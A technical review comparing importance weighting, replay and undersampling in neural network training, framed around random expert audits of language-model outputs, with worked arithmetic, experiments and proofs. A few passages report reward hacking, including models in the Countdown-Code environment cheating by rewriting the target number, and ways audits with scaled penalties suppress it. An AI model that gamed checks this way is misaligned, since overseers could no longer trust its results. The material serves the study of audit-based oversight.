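# Importance Weighting versus Resampling in the Training of Overparameterized Neural Networks

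## Random audits and the three ways to give an audited example more weight

Importance weighting and resampling are ways to train a machine-learning model on data whose proportions differ from those the trainer wants. Importance weighting multiplies an example's error signal by a number to make the example count for more or less, while resampling changes how often the example appears in training. Practitioners use both for problems in which the most important examples are few, such as detecting fraud or rare diseases. The two methods are equivalent in expectation, but in large neural networks they often lead to different models. Since about 2019, researchers have used experiments and proofs to study when the effect of each method lasts.

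Language models write much faster than qualified people can read, so an expert may be able to check only a random share of a model's work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes two causes of the shortage of expert labels. Sometimes only a small group of people can judge the outputs well enough, and sometimes a full evaluation of each output takes too long. Automated tests or a smaller grader model can label the rest, but they make mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit. The trainer therefore has a few trustworthy labels and many doubtful ones, and has to decide how much each trustworthy label should count.

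### An audit of 10,000 outputs

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad in a way that only an expert can see. An evaluator sends each output to the expert with probability 5%, regardless of its content. This probability is the audit rate, p. The expert sees about 500 outputs, and about 10 of them are bad. Each audited output represents 20 outputs, including itself, so its importance weight is 1/p = 20.

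The weight makes the audit's estimate correct on average. Let yᵢ be 1 if output i is bad and 0 if it is good, and let δᵢ be 1 if the expert checks output i and 0 otherwise. The evaluator estimates the number of bad outputs by adding up δᵢ·yᵢ/0.05 over all 10,000, so each bad output the expert finds counts as 20. Since δᵢ equals 1 in 5% of draws, δᵢ/0.05 averages 1, and the whole sum averages the sum of the yᵢ, which is 200. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952). It also works when units have different selection probabilities, as long as none of them is zero.

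"Unbiased" here means that the estimate is right on average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* derives the variance. With independent draws, each bad output contributes (1 − p)/p, or 19, so the variance is 200 × 19 = 3,800 and the standard deviation is about 62. It would not be unusual for an expert to find 7 bad outputs and estimate a total of 140, or to find 13 and estimate 260. Fixing the sample at exactly 500 outputs only lowers the standard deviation to 61. To halve the standard deviation, the evaluator would need to audit about 1,740 outputs.

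The argument depends on the auditor setting the probabilities. In most uses of importance weighting, the trainer has to estimate the weights from data, and Kimura and Hino (2024) note in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that these estimates get much worse when the two populations differ widely. The auditor chose the 5%, so doesn't have to estimate the weights. The draw can still go wrong, for example if experts quietly skip the outputs that take longest to read. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related design, in which a model predicts the expert's verdict on every output and the weighted audits correct its errors. It states that if the evaluator fixes the audit probabilities beforehand and draws each audit independently, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is wrong. A good model can also shrink the 62.

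### From counting to training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Classification usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If that probability is 99%, the loss on the example is 0.01, and if it is 1%, the loss is 4.6. The loss never reaches zero, so the network can always lower it a little by becoming more confident in the correct label. Much of the theory of why importance weights lose their effect during training starts from this fact.

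The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes steps in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets their length. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set. With batches of 50, one pass through the 10,000 outputs, called an epoch, takes 200 steps. Each batch contains two or three audited outputs on average, and the ten bad outputs that the expert found are spread over about ten batches.

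The counting argument also works for gradients. If we replace yᵢ with the gradient of the expert's loss on output i, the weighted sum over the 500 audited outputs equals, on average over random audits, the sum we would have gotten if the expert had read all 10,000. This holds for any parameter setting that doesn't depend on which outputs the expert checked, but long training on the same data breaks that condition.

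### Reweighting, replay and undersampling

Suppose the 9,500 unaudited outputs are also used in training, with cheap labels, and the trainer wants each audited output to count 20 times as much as each unaudited one. There are three ways to do this. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each audited output by 20 and draws it as often as before. Replay, also known as oversampling, leaves the loss unchanged and trains on each audited output 20 times per epoch. Undersampling leaves the audited outputs unchanged and discards 19 of every 20 unaudited ones. People often call both replay and undersampling "resampling", which causes part of the confusion about which methods have a lasting effect.

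| Method | 500 audited outputs | 9,500 unaudited outputs | Examples per epoch | Steps per epoch (batches of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | once each, loss × 20 | once each | 10,000 | 200 |
| Replay | 20 times each | once each | 19,500 | 390 |
| Undersampling | once each | 475 kept, 9,025 removed | 975 | about 20 |

To compare reweighting and replay with the parameters fixed, let A be the sum of the gradients over the audited outputs and U the sum over the unaudited ones. The average gradient of a random draw is (20A + U)/10,000 under reweighting and (20A + U)/19,500 under replay. These differ only in length, by a factor of 1.95. If the trainer removes this factor by scaling the weights to average one, a weight of 20 and 20 repetitions give the same expected gradient. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic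 gradients*, prove the equality for two groups at any value of the parameters. They also show that the noise around this shared average can be much larger for reweighting, which causes its instability in small-batch training. A trainer can also combine the two methods, for example by repeating each audited output five times with a weight of 4. *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization* (2021) uses such combinations to change the noise without changing the expected gradient.

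Undersampling has the same gradient as replay only on average over the possible choices of which 475 outputs to keep. That average is (A + U/20)/975, which equals (20A + U)/19,500. An and colleagues therefore write a single formula for oversampling and undersampling. But their basic model gives all members of a group the same loss function, so deleting an example removes nothing that the remaining ones do not also supply. Real outputs differ from one another, and the 9,025 that the trainer permanently deletes no longer constrain the network. Drawing a new set of 475 every epoch would restore the match with replay. This matters because Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that removing examples clearly affected networks in which the effect of weights had faded.

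None of the three methods adds information about the expert's judgement. Replay turns 500 expert labels into 10,000 rows by copying each label 20 times. The number of bad rows is therefore 20 times the number of bad outputs the expert found, and its standard deviation is still 62. Treating the rows as 10,000 independent labels would give a standard deviation of 14, which greatly understates the uncertainty. If the expert by chance found 5 bad outputs instead of 10, replay would train the network on half the signal it should have had.

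### When the factor of 20 only changes the learning rate

When every training example has the same weight, the weight has the same effect in SGD as changing the learning rate. Suppose the trainer drops the 9,500 unaudited outputs and uses only the 500 with expert labels. Every gradient is then multiplied by 20, and a step with weight 20 and learning rate 0.001 is the same as one with weight 1 and learning rate 0.02. *Active Importance Sampling for Variational Objectives Dominated by Rare Events* (2020) relies on the general rule that any constant factor in the gradient can be absorbed into SGD's learning rate. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size, so the constant cancels almost completely and the effective learning rate barely changes.

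The weight starts to matter when audit rates differ. Suppose a cheap filter flags 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs as suspicious, including 150 of the 200 bad ones. The evaluator splits the same 500 audits evenly, so 250 go to the flagged outputs, at a rate of 25%, and 250 to the other 9,000, at a rate of 2.8%. The weights are now 4 and 36. Without them, the expert would find about 39 bad outputs in 500, or 7.8%, when the true rate is 2%. With them, the estimate again averages 200 bad outputs, and its standard deviation falls from 62 to 47 with the same number of audits. Kimura and Hino define the weight as the overall chance of selection divided by the chance for the particular example, which gives 0.2 for the flagged outputs and 1.8 for the others. These are the weights 4 and 36 divided by 20. At a uniform audit rate, the same formula gives every example a weight of 1, so a uniform weight of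 20 only changes the scale.

It also matters when the loss has other terms. Trainers often add a penalty on large parameters, or one that keeps the model close to its starting point. Multiplying the expert term by 20 makes such a penalty 20 times weaker relative to that term.

The most important case is training on cheap and expert labels together, and reinforcement learning shows it most clearly. The model produces outputs, each earns a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose the cheap check gives each of the 10,000 outputs a reward of 1, while the expert would give the 200 bad ones 0. If a caught bad output gets the expert's 0, bad outputs still earn 0.95 on average, since 95% of them are never caught. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by giving a caught output a reward of a + (c − a)/p, where a is the cheap reward, c is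 the right reward and p is the probability of an audit. Here that is 1 − 20 = −19, which makes the average over caught and uncaught bad outputs exactly 0.

Li and colleagues also trained models with and without this factor. In Countdown-Code, a small programming environment where a model can cheat by rewriting the target number, a cheat that passes the basic test earns 1.2 and an honest failure earns 0.2. They wanted cheats to earn −0.8 and audited 28% of the outputs that passed. When they randomly audited whole groups of answers and gave caught cheats a plain −0.8, about half of all outputs were cheats by the end of training. The likely reason is that a cheat still earned 0.64 on average, about three times the reward of an honest failure. When they audited single outputs at random and gave caught cheats the scaled reward of −5.94, cheating fell below 1% in all three runs. These results agree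 with the arithmetic, but the comparison is not clean because the unscaled result comes from a single run that also differed in the unit of audit and seemingly in how the rewards were normalized.

Normalization can undo the whole correction. Li and colleagues used GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), an algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's average. Many versions then divide the scores by the group's standard deviation, which a single reward of −5.94 inflates. For a group of four cheats and four honest failures, they calculated the expected push on the cheats as +0.468 with no audit, −0.468 with a full audit, and +0.016, close to zero, with the scaled random audits. In training, a single run with this normalization ended with 19% cheats. The weight of 1/p guarantees the right average only if every later step is linear, and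 dividing by a random spread, capping large gradients and using Adam are all nonlinear.

Training can go better or worse even when the average is correct. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) audited outputs at different rates and adjusted the fine to keep its expected size the same. Raising the rate from 2% to 20% increased the model's win rate with a judge by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with large fines did little better than no audits. Part of the gain may have come from the audits also replacing the usual reward with a more accurate one, which happened more often at the higher rate.

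### A fixed pool or a stream of fresh outputs

How the trainer uses the 500 audited outputs over time matters as much as the weight. The trainer can store the 10,000 outputs and pass over them for many epochs, or have the model write new outputs at every step, audit some of them at random, update, and move on. Byrd and Lipton's main image experiment used a fixed pool of 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs for 1,000 epochs. Li and colleagues instead drew 256 new outputs at each of 40 steps, about 10,000 in total, and did not train on them for many epochs.

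In a stream, the current parameters depend on earlier audits but not on the next draw, so the weighted gradient is correct on average at every step. In a fixed pool, this is true only at the start of training. After a few epochs, the parameters have adapted to the 500 outputs that the expert read. The network's loss on them is lower than it would be on the other 9,500, so multiplying that loss by 20 underestimates the loss over all 10,000.

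How far this goes depends on the size of the network. An overparameterized network has enough parameters to fit every training example, even ones with wrong labels. A training set is separable for a model that can classify all of it correctly, so nearly every training set is separable for an overparameterized network. A small model has to make some errors. Byrd and Lipton give the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve, where the line must miss somewhere and the weights determine where. A network that can get all 10,000 outputs right doesn't have to choose which errors to make, so the weights can affect it only through the path that training takes. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect of the weights faded as the epochs went by. Most findings on fading weights come from this setting, with a fixed pool, a separable training set, cross-entropy loss and many epochs.

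Much real training falls between the two. Ye and Benton's models write fresh outputs throughout, but the cheap grader that scores them learns from a growing pool of expert feedback, collected in batches every few hundred steps. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained on fixed sets of cheap and expert labels but stopped once performance on held-out examples no longer improved, often at a point where a weight still has some effect. Training on a stream can also work when only some outputs are audited. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model on a digit-replacement task whose automatic check covered only the last two digits. Without audits, the model passed the check 99.4% of the time and was correct 2.2% of the time. A correction based on expert-quality labels raised correctness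 to 97.2% when they audited every accepted output and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. This was one toy task, and its 20 rounds of training were too few to show whether the effect would last.

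## Experiments in which importance weights fade over long training

Most of what researchers believe about fading weights goes back to experiments by Byrd and Lipton. They started from a proof about linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. If such a classifier can separate its training data, long training with cross-entropy loss moves its boundary toward the max-margin solution, whose smallest distance to any training example is as large as possible. Only the positions of the examples determine this boundary, so multiplying an example's loss by a weight doesn't move it. The proof doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, but Byrd and Lipton suspected that these would behave the same way because they can separate almost any training set. They tested this on images and text.

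### Cats against dogs

The main test used 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, to tell cats from dogs, and multiplied the loss on one class by a factor between 1 and 1/256. This gave 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of dogs to 256:1 in favor of cats. For each weighting they trained nine networks from different random starting points, called seeds. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs in batches of 16, a total of 625,000 steps.

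They measured the share of test images that each network labelled as dogs. The test set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, so a weight that still had an effect would pull the share away from 50%. They also counted the labels on test images from the other eight classes and on 1,000 images of random noise. These images have no correct label in this task, so a bias toward one class should be easiest to see in them.

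Early in training, the share of images that the networks labelled as dogs followed the weights. The differences between weightings then shrank, and after 1,000 epochs most gave about the same share as no weighting. This was true for images of cats and dogs, images from the other eight classes, and noise, which nearly every network labelled as cats. Test accuracy was between 80% and 85% throughout.

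Two networks can both label half of the pictures as dogs and still disagree about which half, so Byrd and Lipton also compared labels picture by picture. They had the nine networks with the same weighting vote on each test picture, and on average 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label. Networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their seed agreed 78% of the time. On pictures from the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%. Changing the weight seems to matter no more than changing the seed, although voting averages away much of the noise from the seeds and so makes the weightings look more alike than a comparison of single networks would. Agreement was not very high in either comparison. If it means the share that chose the more common label, as it seems to, coin flips would score about 60% among 17 weightings and 64% among nine networks.

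The 20:1 ratio from the audit example is well within the range they tested, but they only ever scaled down the loss of one class, so no step was larger than it would have been without weights. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the instability that multiplying a loss by 20 can cause in small batches.

### The period in which weights help

The shares of dogs began to converge only long after the networks had classified every training picture correctly, and the effect of more extreme weights took longer to fade. Ordinary training often stops well before this point.

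Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of importance weights fade most clearly with BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to particular text tasks with a short extra round of training called fine-tuning, usually 3 or 4 epochs long. They fine-tuned it on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and lowered the weight of one class in steps of a factor of four. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. After the usual 3 or 4 epochs, the weights would still have clearly affected the model.

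The test set of cats and dogs is as balanced as the training set, so it can't be used to find out whether weights are useful. To find out, Byrd and Lipton trained a small network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They gave one class a share ρ of the total weight and split the rest evenly among the other nine. At ρ = 0.5 the chosen class counts 9 times as much as any other, and at ρ = 0.9 it counts 81 times as much. They weighted the test accuracy in the same way, to imitate a class that is much more common in use than in training. Weighting improved this accuracy early on, but the benefit faded. Some networks needed up to 200 epochs to settle, whereas Lipton, Wang and Smola had trained for only 10 epochs when they recommended weights for this problem in 2018.

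Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, tracked the early training of a small convolutional network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without class weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. When they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, the network had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70.

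A simplified model that can be solved exactly offers a possible explanation for the pattern. It uses the squared loss, the squared distance between the output and its target. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first, or about 3.2 times as long for R = 10. With weights equal to the inverse square root of each class's frequency, this factor never exceeds √2, and for R = 10 it is 1.13. The weighted and unweighted versions reach the same solution, so in this model weighting only changes how soon the network learns the rare classes, and stopping early preserves that early advantage. The experiment used only 220 training images, and the model covers only accuracy on the training data, so neither is enough to determine when to stop training.

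### Changes to the training recipe

Byrd and Lipton repeated the image experiment with several changes, to see whether the fading depended on some detail of their setup.

| Change | Effect of the weights after 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters) | Some effect returned |
| Residual network with batch normalization | Some effect remained |
| The same residual network without batch normalization | Faded, as in the first network |
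| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | Faded |
| Adam in place of SGD | Faded |
| 5% of the training labels flipped | Faded almost completely |
| Cars and trucks in place of cats and dogs | Faded |

With clean labels, the weights might have nothing to correct, because a clear picture of a cat is a cat however much dogs count. Flipping 5% of the labels in each class gives them something to correct. One in 20 pictures that look like cats is then labelled "dog", so once a dog counts more than 19 times as much as a cat (0.95/0.05), labelling everything as a dog gives the lowest weighted loss over all possible pictures. Yet the share of pictures that the networks classified as dogs hardly changed, because the networks could fit the 500 wrong labels along with the right ones.

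L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. The proofs of fading require the parameters to grow without limit, and the penalty prevents this. When Byrd and Lipton used a coefficient of 0.001, networks trained with different importance weights still differed at the end. They found this remedy unsatisfactory because the effect of a weight then depends on the size of the penalty. Setting an example's weight to 20 doesn't make it count 20 times as much under an arbitrary penalty. The penalty also slowed the convergence of all the networks, so some of the effect may have been a delay in fading. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, doesn't penalize large parameters and didn't restore the effect of the weights.

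The result for batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of each batch, is harder to explain. Byrd and Lipton first thought that it might work like L2 regularization by limiting the growth of the parameters. But the last layer of these networks, which batch normalization doesn't touch, still had large parameters, so they left the cause open. This one network is too little evidence to rely on batch normalization to keep an audit's weight from fading. The runs with Adam and with cars and trucks are also weaker evidence than the main test, because Byrd and Lipton report no spread across seeds for them.

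### Removing pictures instead of weighting them

In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat images or some of the dog images from the training set. The trained networks assigned more images to the class that had kept all its images, whether they were tested on cats and dogs, the other eight classes or random noise. Byrd and Lipton then scaled down the loss on the larger class by the same factor by which they had cut the smaller one, which should have canceled the imbalance, but the networks still favored the larger class.

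Byrd and Lipton concluded that removing examples could be an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it unbalanced a balanced set rather than cutting down the larger class of an unbalanced one. Removing dogs also changes both the class proportions and the number of dogs the network can learn from. Weighting can't restore the information in the missing pictures, which may explain part of its failure. The contrast is still striking, because weighting the loss by ratios of up to 256:1 had almost no lasting effect on the balanced set.

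Byrd and Lipton did not test replay, but the theory of linear models predicts that its effect should fade just as that of weighting does. If the positions of the examples alone determine the final boundary, a copy of a picture adds nothing, because it lies where the original does. Byrd and Lipton also mention that oversampling does not change the max-margin solution.

### Repetitions since 2019

Two theoretical papers include small tests that agree with the 2019 results. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, trained linear models and a network with five hidden units on synthetic two-dimensional data. On separable data, weights changed how fast the models approached the max-margin solution but not the solution itself. Training was faster when the examples closest to the boundary had the largest weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022),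 in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The weighted and unweighted models ended with the same parameters, even though the loss was squared error instead of cross-entropy.

Zhai and colleagues also tested group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It reached the same parameters as unweighted training. They also review earlier work in which large networks trained with such methods, without regularization, ended up with the same low test performance as unweighted training after enough epochs. So adjusting the weights during training doesn't by itself prevent their effect from fading.

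The most direct repetition is Vo and Truong (2025), *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. They used the same cat and dog pictures and the same type of network, with seven weightings from 128:1 to 1:128, three seeds and 500 epochs. By about epoch 230, the networks trained with every weighting labelled about half of the cats and dogs as dogs, along with about 30% of the pictures from the other eight classes. As before, dropout made no difference and L2 regularization restored some of the effect. Vo and Truong compared only these shares, not the labels given to individual pictures.

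Vo and Truong also made the set unbalanced, at ratios up to 16:1, which leaves about 310 pictures in the smaller class. As in 2019, weights didn't correct the preference for the larger class. L2 regularization didn't help here, although it had on the balanced set. They suspect that the different sizes of the training sets play a part. The result matters to anyone who plans to combine large weights with an L2 penalty, since an audited pool is always unbalanced, but it isn't conclusive because it comes from three seeds and a single penalty strength.

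In one of their experiments, the effect of the weights lasted. On artificial data in the shape of two interlocking half-moons, with ten times as many examples of one class, a small network trained with weights was still much better than an unweighted one after 10,000 epochs, even though it had almost perfectly separated the two classes. Their learning rate for the artificial data was about 0.0001, compared with Byrd and Lipton's 0.045, so the weights may have needed more time to fade. The lower learning rate can't fully explain the result, because on balanced half-moons the same kind of network had lost the effect of the weights by then.

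A last test grouped cats and dogs into one class and cars and trucks into another. All the methods had a test accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing, so the test gives no information about weights. Telling animals from vehicles is easier than telling cats from dogs, so something probably went wrong in the setup.

### Models that cannot fit their data

Weights keep their effect when the model has to make errors. Vo and Truong also trained logistic regression on the half-moons, which no straight line can separate. After 10,000 epochs, its boundary still put more points on the side of the class with the higher weight. Xu and colleagues found that weights also permanently shift the boundary of linear models when the classes overlap.

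Importance weighting can also help when the network is small and data is plentiful. In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2024) trained networks with a single hidden layer to imitate a slow control algorithm for a power converter. They gave more weight to the operating conditions that occur most often in practice, which measurably improved the controller. They knew of the results on fading weights but argued that overparameterization would hardly ever arise in their field, because the networks must be tiny to run fast enough and the algorithm can generate as much training data as they like.

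A large network also often can't separate its training data when all of it except the last layer is frozen. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, fine-tuned an image network on unbalanced data and then retrained only its last layer on 20 to 1,000 new pictures, ten times for each setting. One task was to recognize straight hair in photographs of celebrities, 21% of which showed it. Raising the weight of the rarer class increased its accuracy and reduced that of the common class.

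They also found that the usual weight is too small here. Let r be the size of the common class divided by that of the rare one, π the share of the rare class, and δ the number of features per training example. For normally distributed data and squared loss, the weight that makes the two error rates equal is

r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ).

With a rare class of 20% and one feature for every five examples, r is 4 and the formula gives 7. The right weight grows without limit as δ approaches 2π, and beyond that point no weight can equalize the errors. Weights therefore lose their effect gradually as data get scarcer, well before the model can fit every example. In the hair experiment with 20 pictures, a weight from this formula gave a much lower error on the worse class than the usual ratio. With 1,000 pictures, it wasn't the best weight. The formula also needs an estimate of how many features matter,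 for which the paper used a rule of thumb.

### Tests on language models

Byrd and Lipton, and the researchers who repeated their work, trained classifiers on fixed datasets for many epochs, so their results can't be carried over to models that see most of their data only once or learn from rewards. Experiments with larger language models are closer to those cases, and in several of them importance weights still mattered at the end of training.

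Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Seven-eighths of the text was general knowledge and one-eighth was mathematics. Doubling the loss on mathematics, without changing the mixture of text, raised the final score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%. Higher weights, up to seven, improved mathematics further but eventually worsened general knowledge.

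So the weight still had an effect at the end of training. The model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, far too many to predict perfectly, which makes it more like a small model with plenty of data than like the cats-and-dogs network. In a run with four times as many tokens and a weight that adjusted automatically during training, the gain on GSM8K was 13.6 points, so the effect showed no sign of fading with longer training. Most of these figures come from single runs, so a one-point difference on MMLU could be chance, but an 11-point difference on GSM8K is hard to explain that way.

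Fine-tuning is closer to the audit problem, since it uses smaller sets. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) weights each example by how easy it is for the pretrained model. On Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, weighting whole examples worked much better than weighting individual tokens. Most token weights were either 0 or 1, and the model then hardly learned the new task. A weight of 0 is the same as deleting the token, so this result is about removal, which also had a lasting effect in the 2019 experiments.

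There is little evidence from learning from rewards. *LaSeR* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model both to solve problems and to judge whether its own answers are right. Right and wrong answers are rarely equally common, and without weights the judgments leaned toward the more common kind. Weighting the loss by class made the judgments more balanced over training, while the model still solved the problems about as accurately. The experiment compares only two training curves for one model, and because the model trains on a stream of new answers, it can't show whether weights fade over many epochs on a fixed pool.

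## Proofs that weights stop mattering once the data are fitted

Every training run must end, so an experiment can't determine whether a weight's remaining effect would have disappeared with more epochs, but for simple models a proof can. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the result that Byrd and Lipton started from in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. "Implicit bias" here means a training method's tendency to pick one particular solution when many fit the data equally well.

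### Training that never reaches a minimum

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a parameter, adds up the results to get a score, and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the score. The example's margin before any scaling, m, is the size of the score, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Dividing m by the length of the parameter vector gives the example's signed distance from the boundary. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is almost exactly e^(−m) for large m.

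If the classifier can separate the data, some setting of its parameters gives every example a positive margin m. Doubling the value of every parameter then doubles every m, which lowers the loss on every example without moving the boundary. No finite setting therefore minimizes the loss, and gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the parameters. Only the direction of the parameter vector can converge, and this direction determines the boundary.

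Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction. After t steps, the parameters equal ŵ · ln t plus a remainder, where ŵ points in that direction. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. The theorem holds from any starting point, but it assumes separable data, a loss that falls exponentially at large margins, a small fixed learning rate and no regularization. The error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore makes the loss about a thousand times smaller but only halves the error in the direction.

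Training approaches the max-margin solution because the exponential loss gives the examples nearest the boundary much larger gradients. Suppose the nearest example has m = 10 and another, twice as far away, has m = 20. The nearest one then contributes e^10, or about 22,000, times as much to the gradient. A weight of 20 on the farther example is too small to offset that ratio, which keeps growing as the parameters grow. Eventually only the nearest examples, called support vectors, still influence the direction of the parameters.

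### One positive and one negative example

Under exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by a weight w is the same as lowering its margin m by ln w, because w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)). For w = 20 this shift is about 3.0, and it stays the same as the margins grow.

We can work out the smallest possible case exactly. Take a positive example at x = +1 with weight 20 and a negative example at x = −1 with weight 1. The model's score is ax + b, so the positive example has margin a + b and the negative one has margin a − b. The loss is

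20e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b)).

Train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from a = b = 0. The time t then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The parameters change according to

da/dt = 20e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b))
db/dt = 20e^(−(a + b)) − e^(−(a − b)).

Adding the two equations shows that the positive example's margin grows at 40 times its own exponential loss, and subtracting them gives a factor of 2 for the negative example. The solutions are ln(1 + 40t) for the positive example's margin and ln(1 + 2t) for the negative example's. The boundary, where ax + b = 0, is at x = −b/a, which equals the negative example's margin minus the positive example's, divided by their sum.

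| Time t | Margin of the positive example | Margin of the negative example | Difference | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.71 | 1.10 | 2.62 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 8.29 | 5.30 | 2.99 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.50 | 14.51 | 3.00 | −0.09 |

With equal weights the boundary would stay at 0, halfway between the examples, which is also the max-margin solution. The weight of 20 immediately pushes it toward the negative example, to about −0.90. The difference between the margins then levels off at ln 20, about 3.0, while their sum keeps growing, so the boundary drifts back toward 0, but so slowly that it reaches −0.01 only at about t = 10^64. Even a weight of 400 would only double the difference, to 6.0.

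This effect can be estimated for a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Its training loss was 0.03 after 100 epochs and 0.00003 after 4,000, which corresponds to typical margins of about 3.5 and 10.4. A shift of 3.0 is 85% of the smaller margin and 29% of the larger one. The estimate is crude because a few hard images dominate the average loss, but it fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that weights lose their effect over hundreds of epochs and that extreme weights take longer.

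In the same run, the network's error rate on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes as its parameters grew. A trainer who stops when the validation loss starts to rise will often stop early without meaning to, while the importance weights still have an effect.

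### Why replay ends at the same boundary

Repeating the positive example 20 times instead of giving it a weight of 20 leaves the loss unchanged, since the sum of 20 identical terms e^(−(a + b)) and one term e^(−(a − b)) is the same function as before. The parameters therefore follow the same path, and the boundary drifts back to 0 in the same way. If the trainer averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, replay divides the loss by 21 and reweighting divides it by 2, so replay takes 10.5 times as long to cover the same path.

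Copying examples in a separable dataset doesn't change the max-margin solution, and Soudry and colleagues' theorem allows datasets that contain copies, so the theorem already proves that the effect of replay fades. When the trainer computes the gradient on the full dataset, giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as including that many copies of it, so the theorem also covers those weights.

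Small batches don't change this for plain SGD. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), a linear classifier trained at a fixed learning rate reaches zero error whether SGD samples examples with or without replacement. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, cite a proof that SGD approaches the same max-margin solution at any batch size.

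Removing an example, unlike repeating or reweighting it, can move the final boundary, because the example may be a support vector. If the data also include a second negative example at x = −0.2, the final boundary is at 0.4, halfway between −0.2 and +1, no matter how often the trainer repeats any of the three examples or how heavily it weights them. Deleting the example at −0.2 moves the final boundary back to 0, while deleting the one at −1 changes nothing because it isn't a support vector.

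Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, studied linear classifiers on data with far more features than examples, where each class is a cloud of random points around its own center. In their approximation, every training example becomes a support vector, so in high dimensions most deletions may change the solution. They also found that the shared limit is poor for rare classes, because noise from the majority examples dominates the rare class's parameters. They write that neither reweighting nor resampling has much effect once the training loss reaches zero. This fits replay but is too broad for undersampling, which can change the set of support vectors.

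### What changes with Adam

Soudry and colleagues showed on a small dataset that Adam doesn't approach the usual max-margin solution. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that when Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, it maximizes the smallest margin relative to the size of the largest parameter instead of the length of the parameter vector. Copies of an example don't change this solution either, so the effects of weighting and replaying examples should both fade as training continues.

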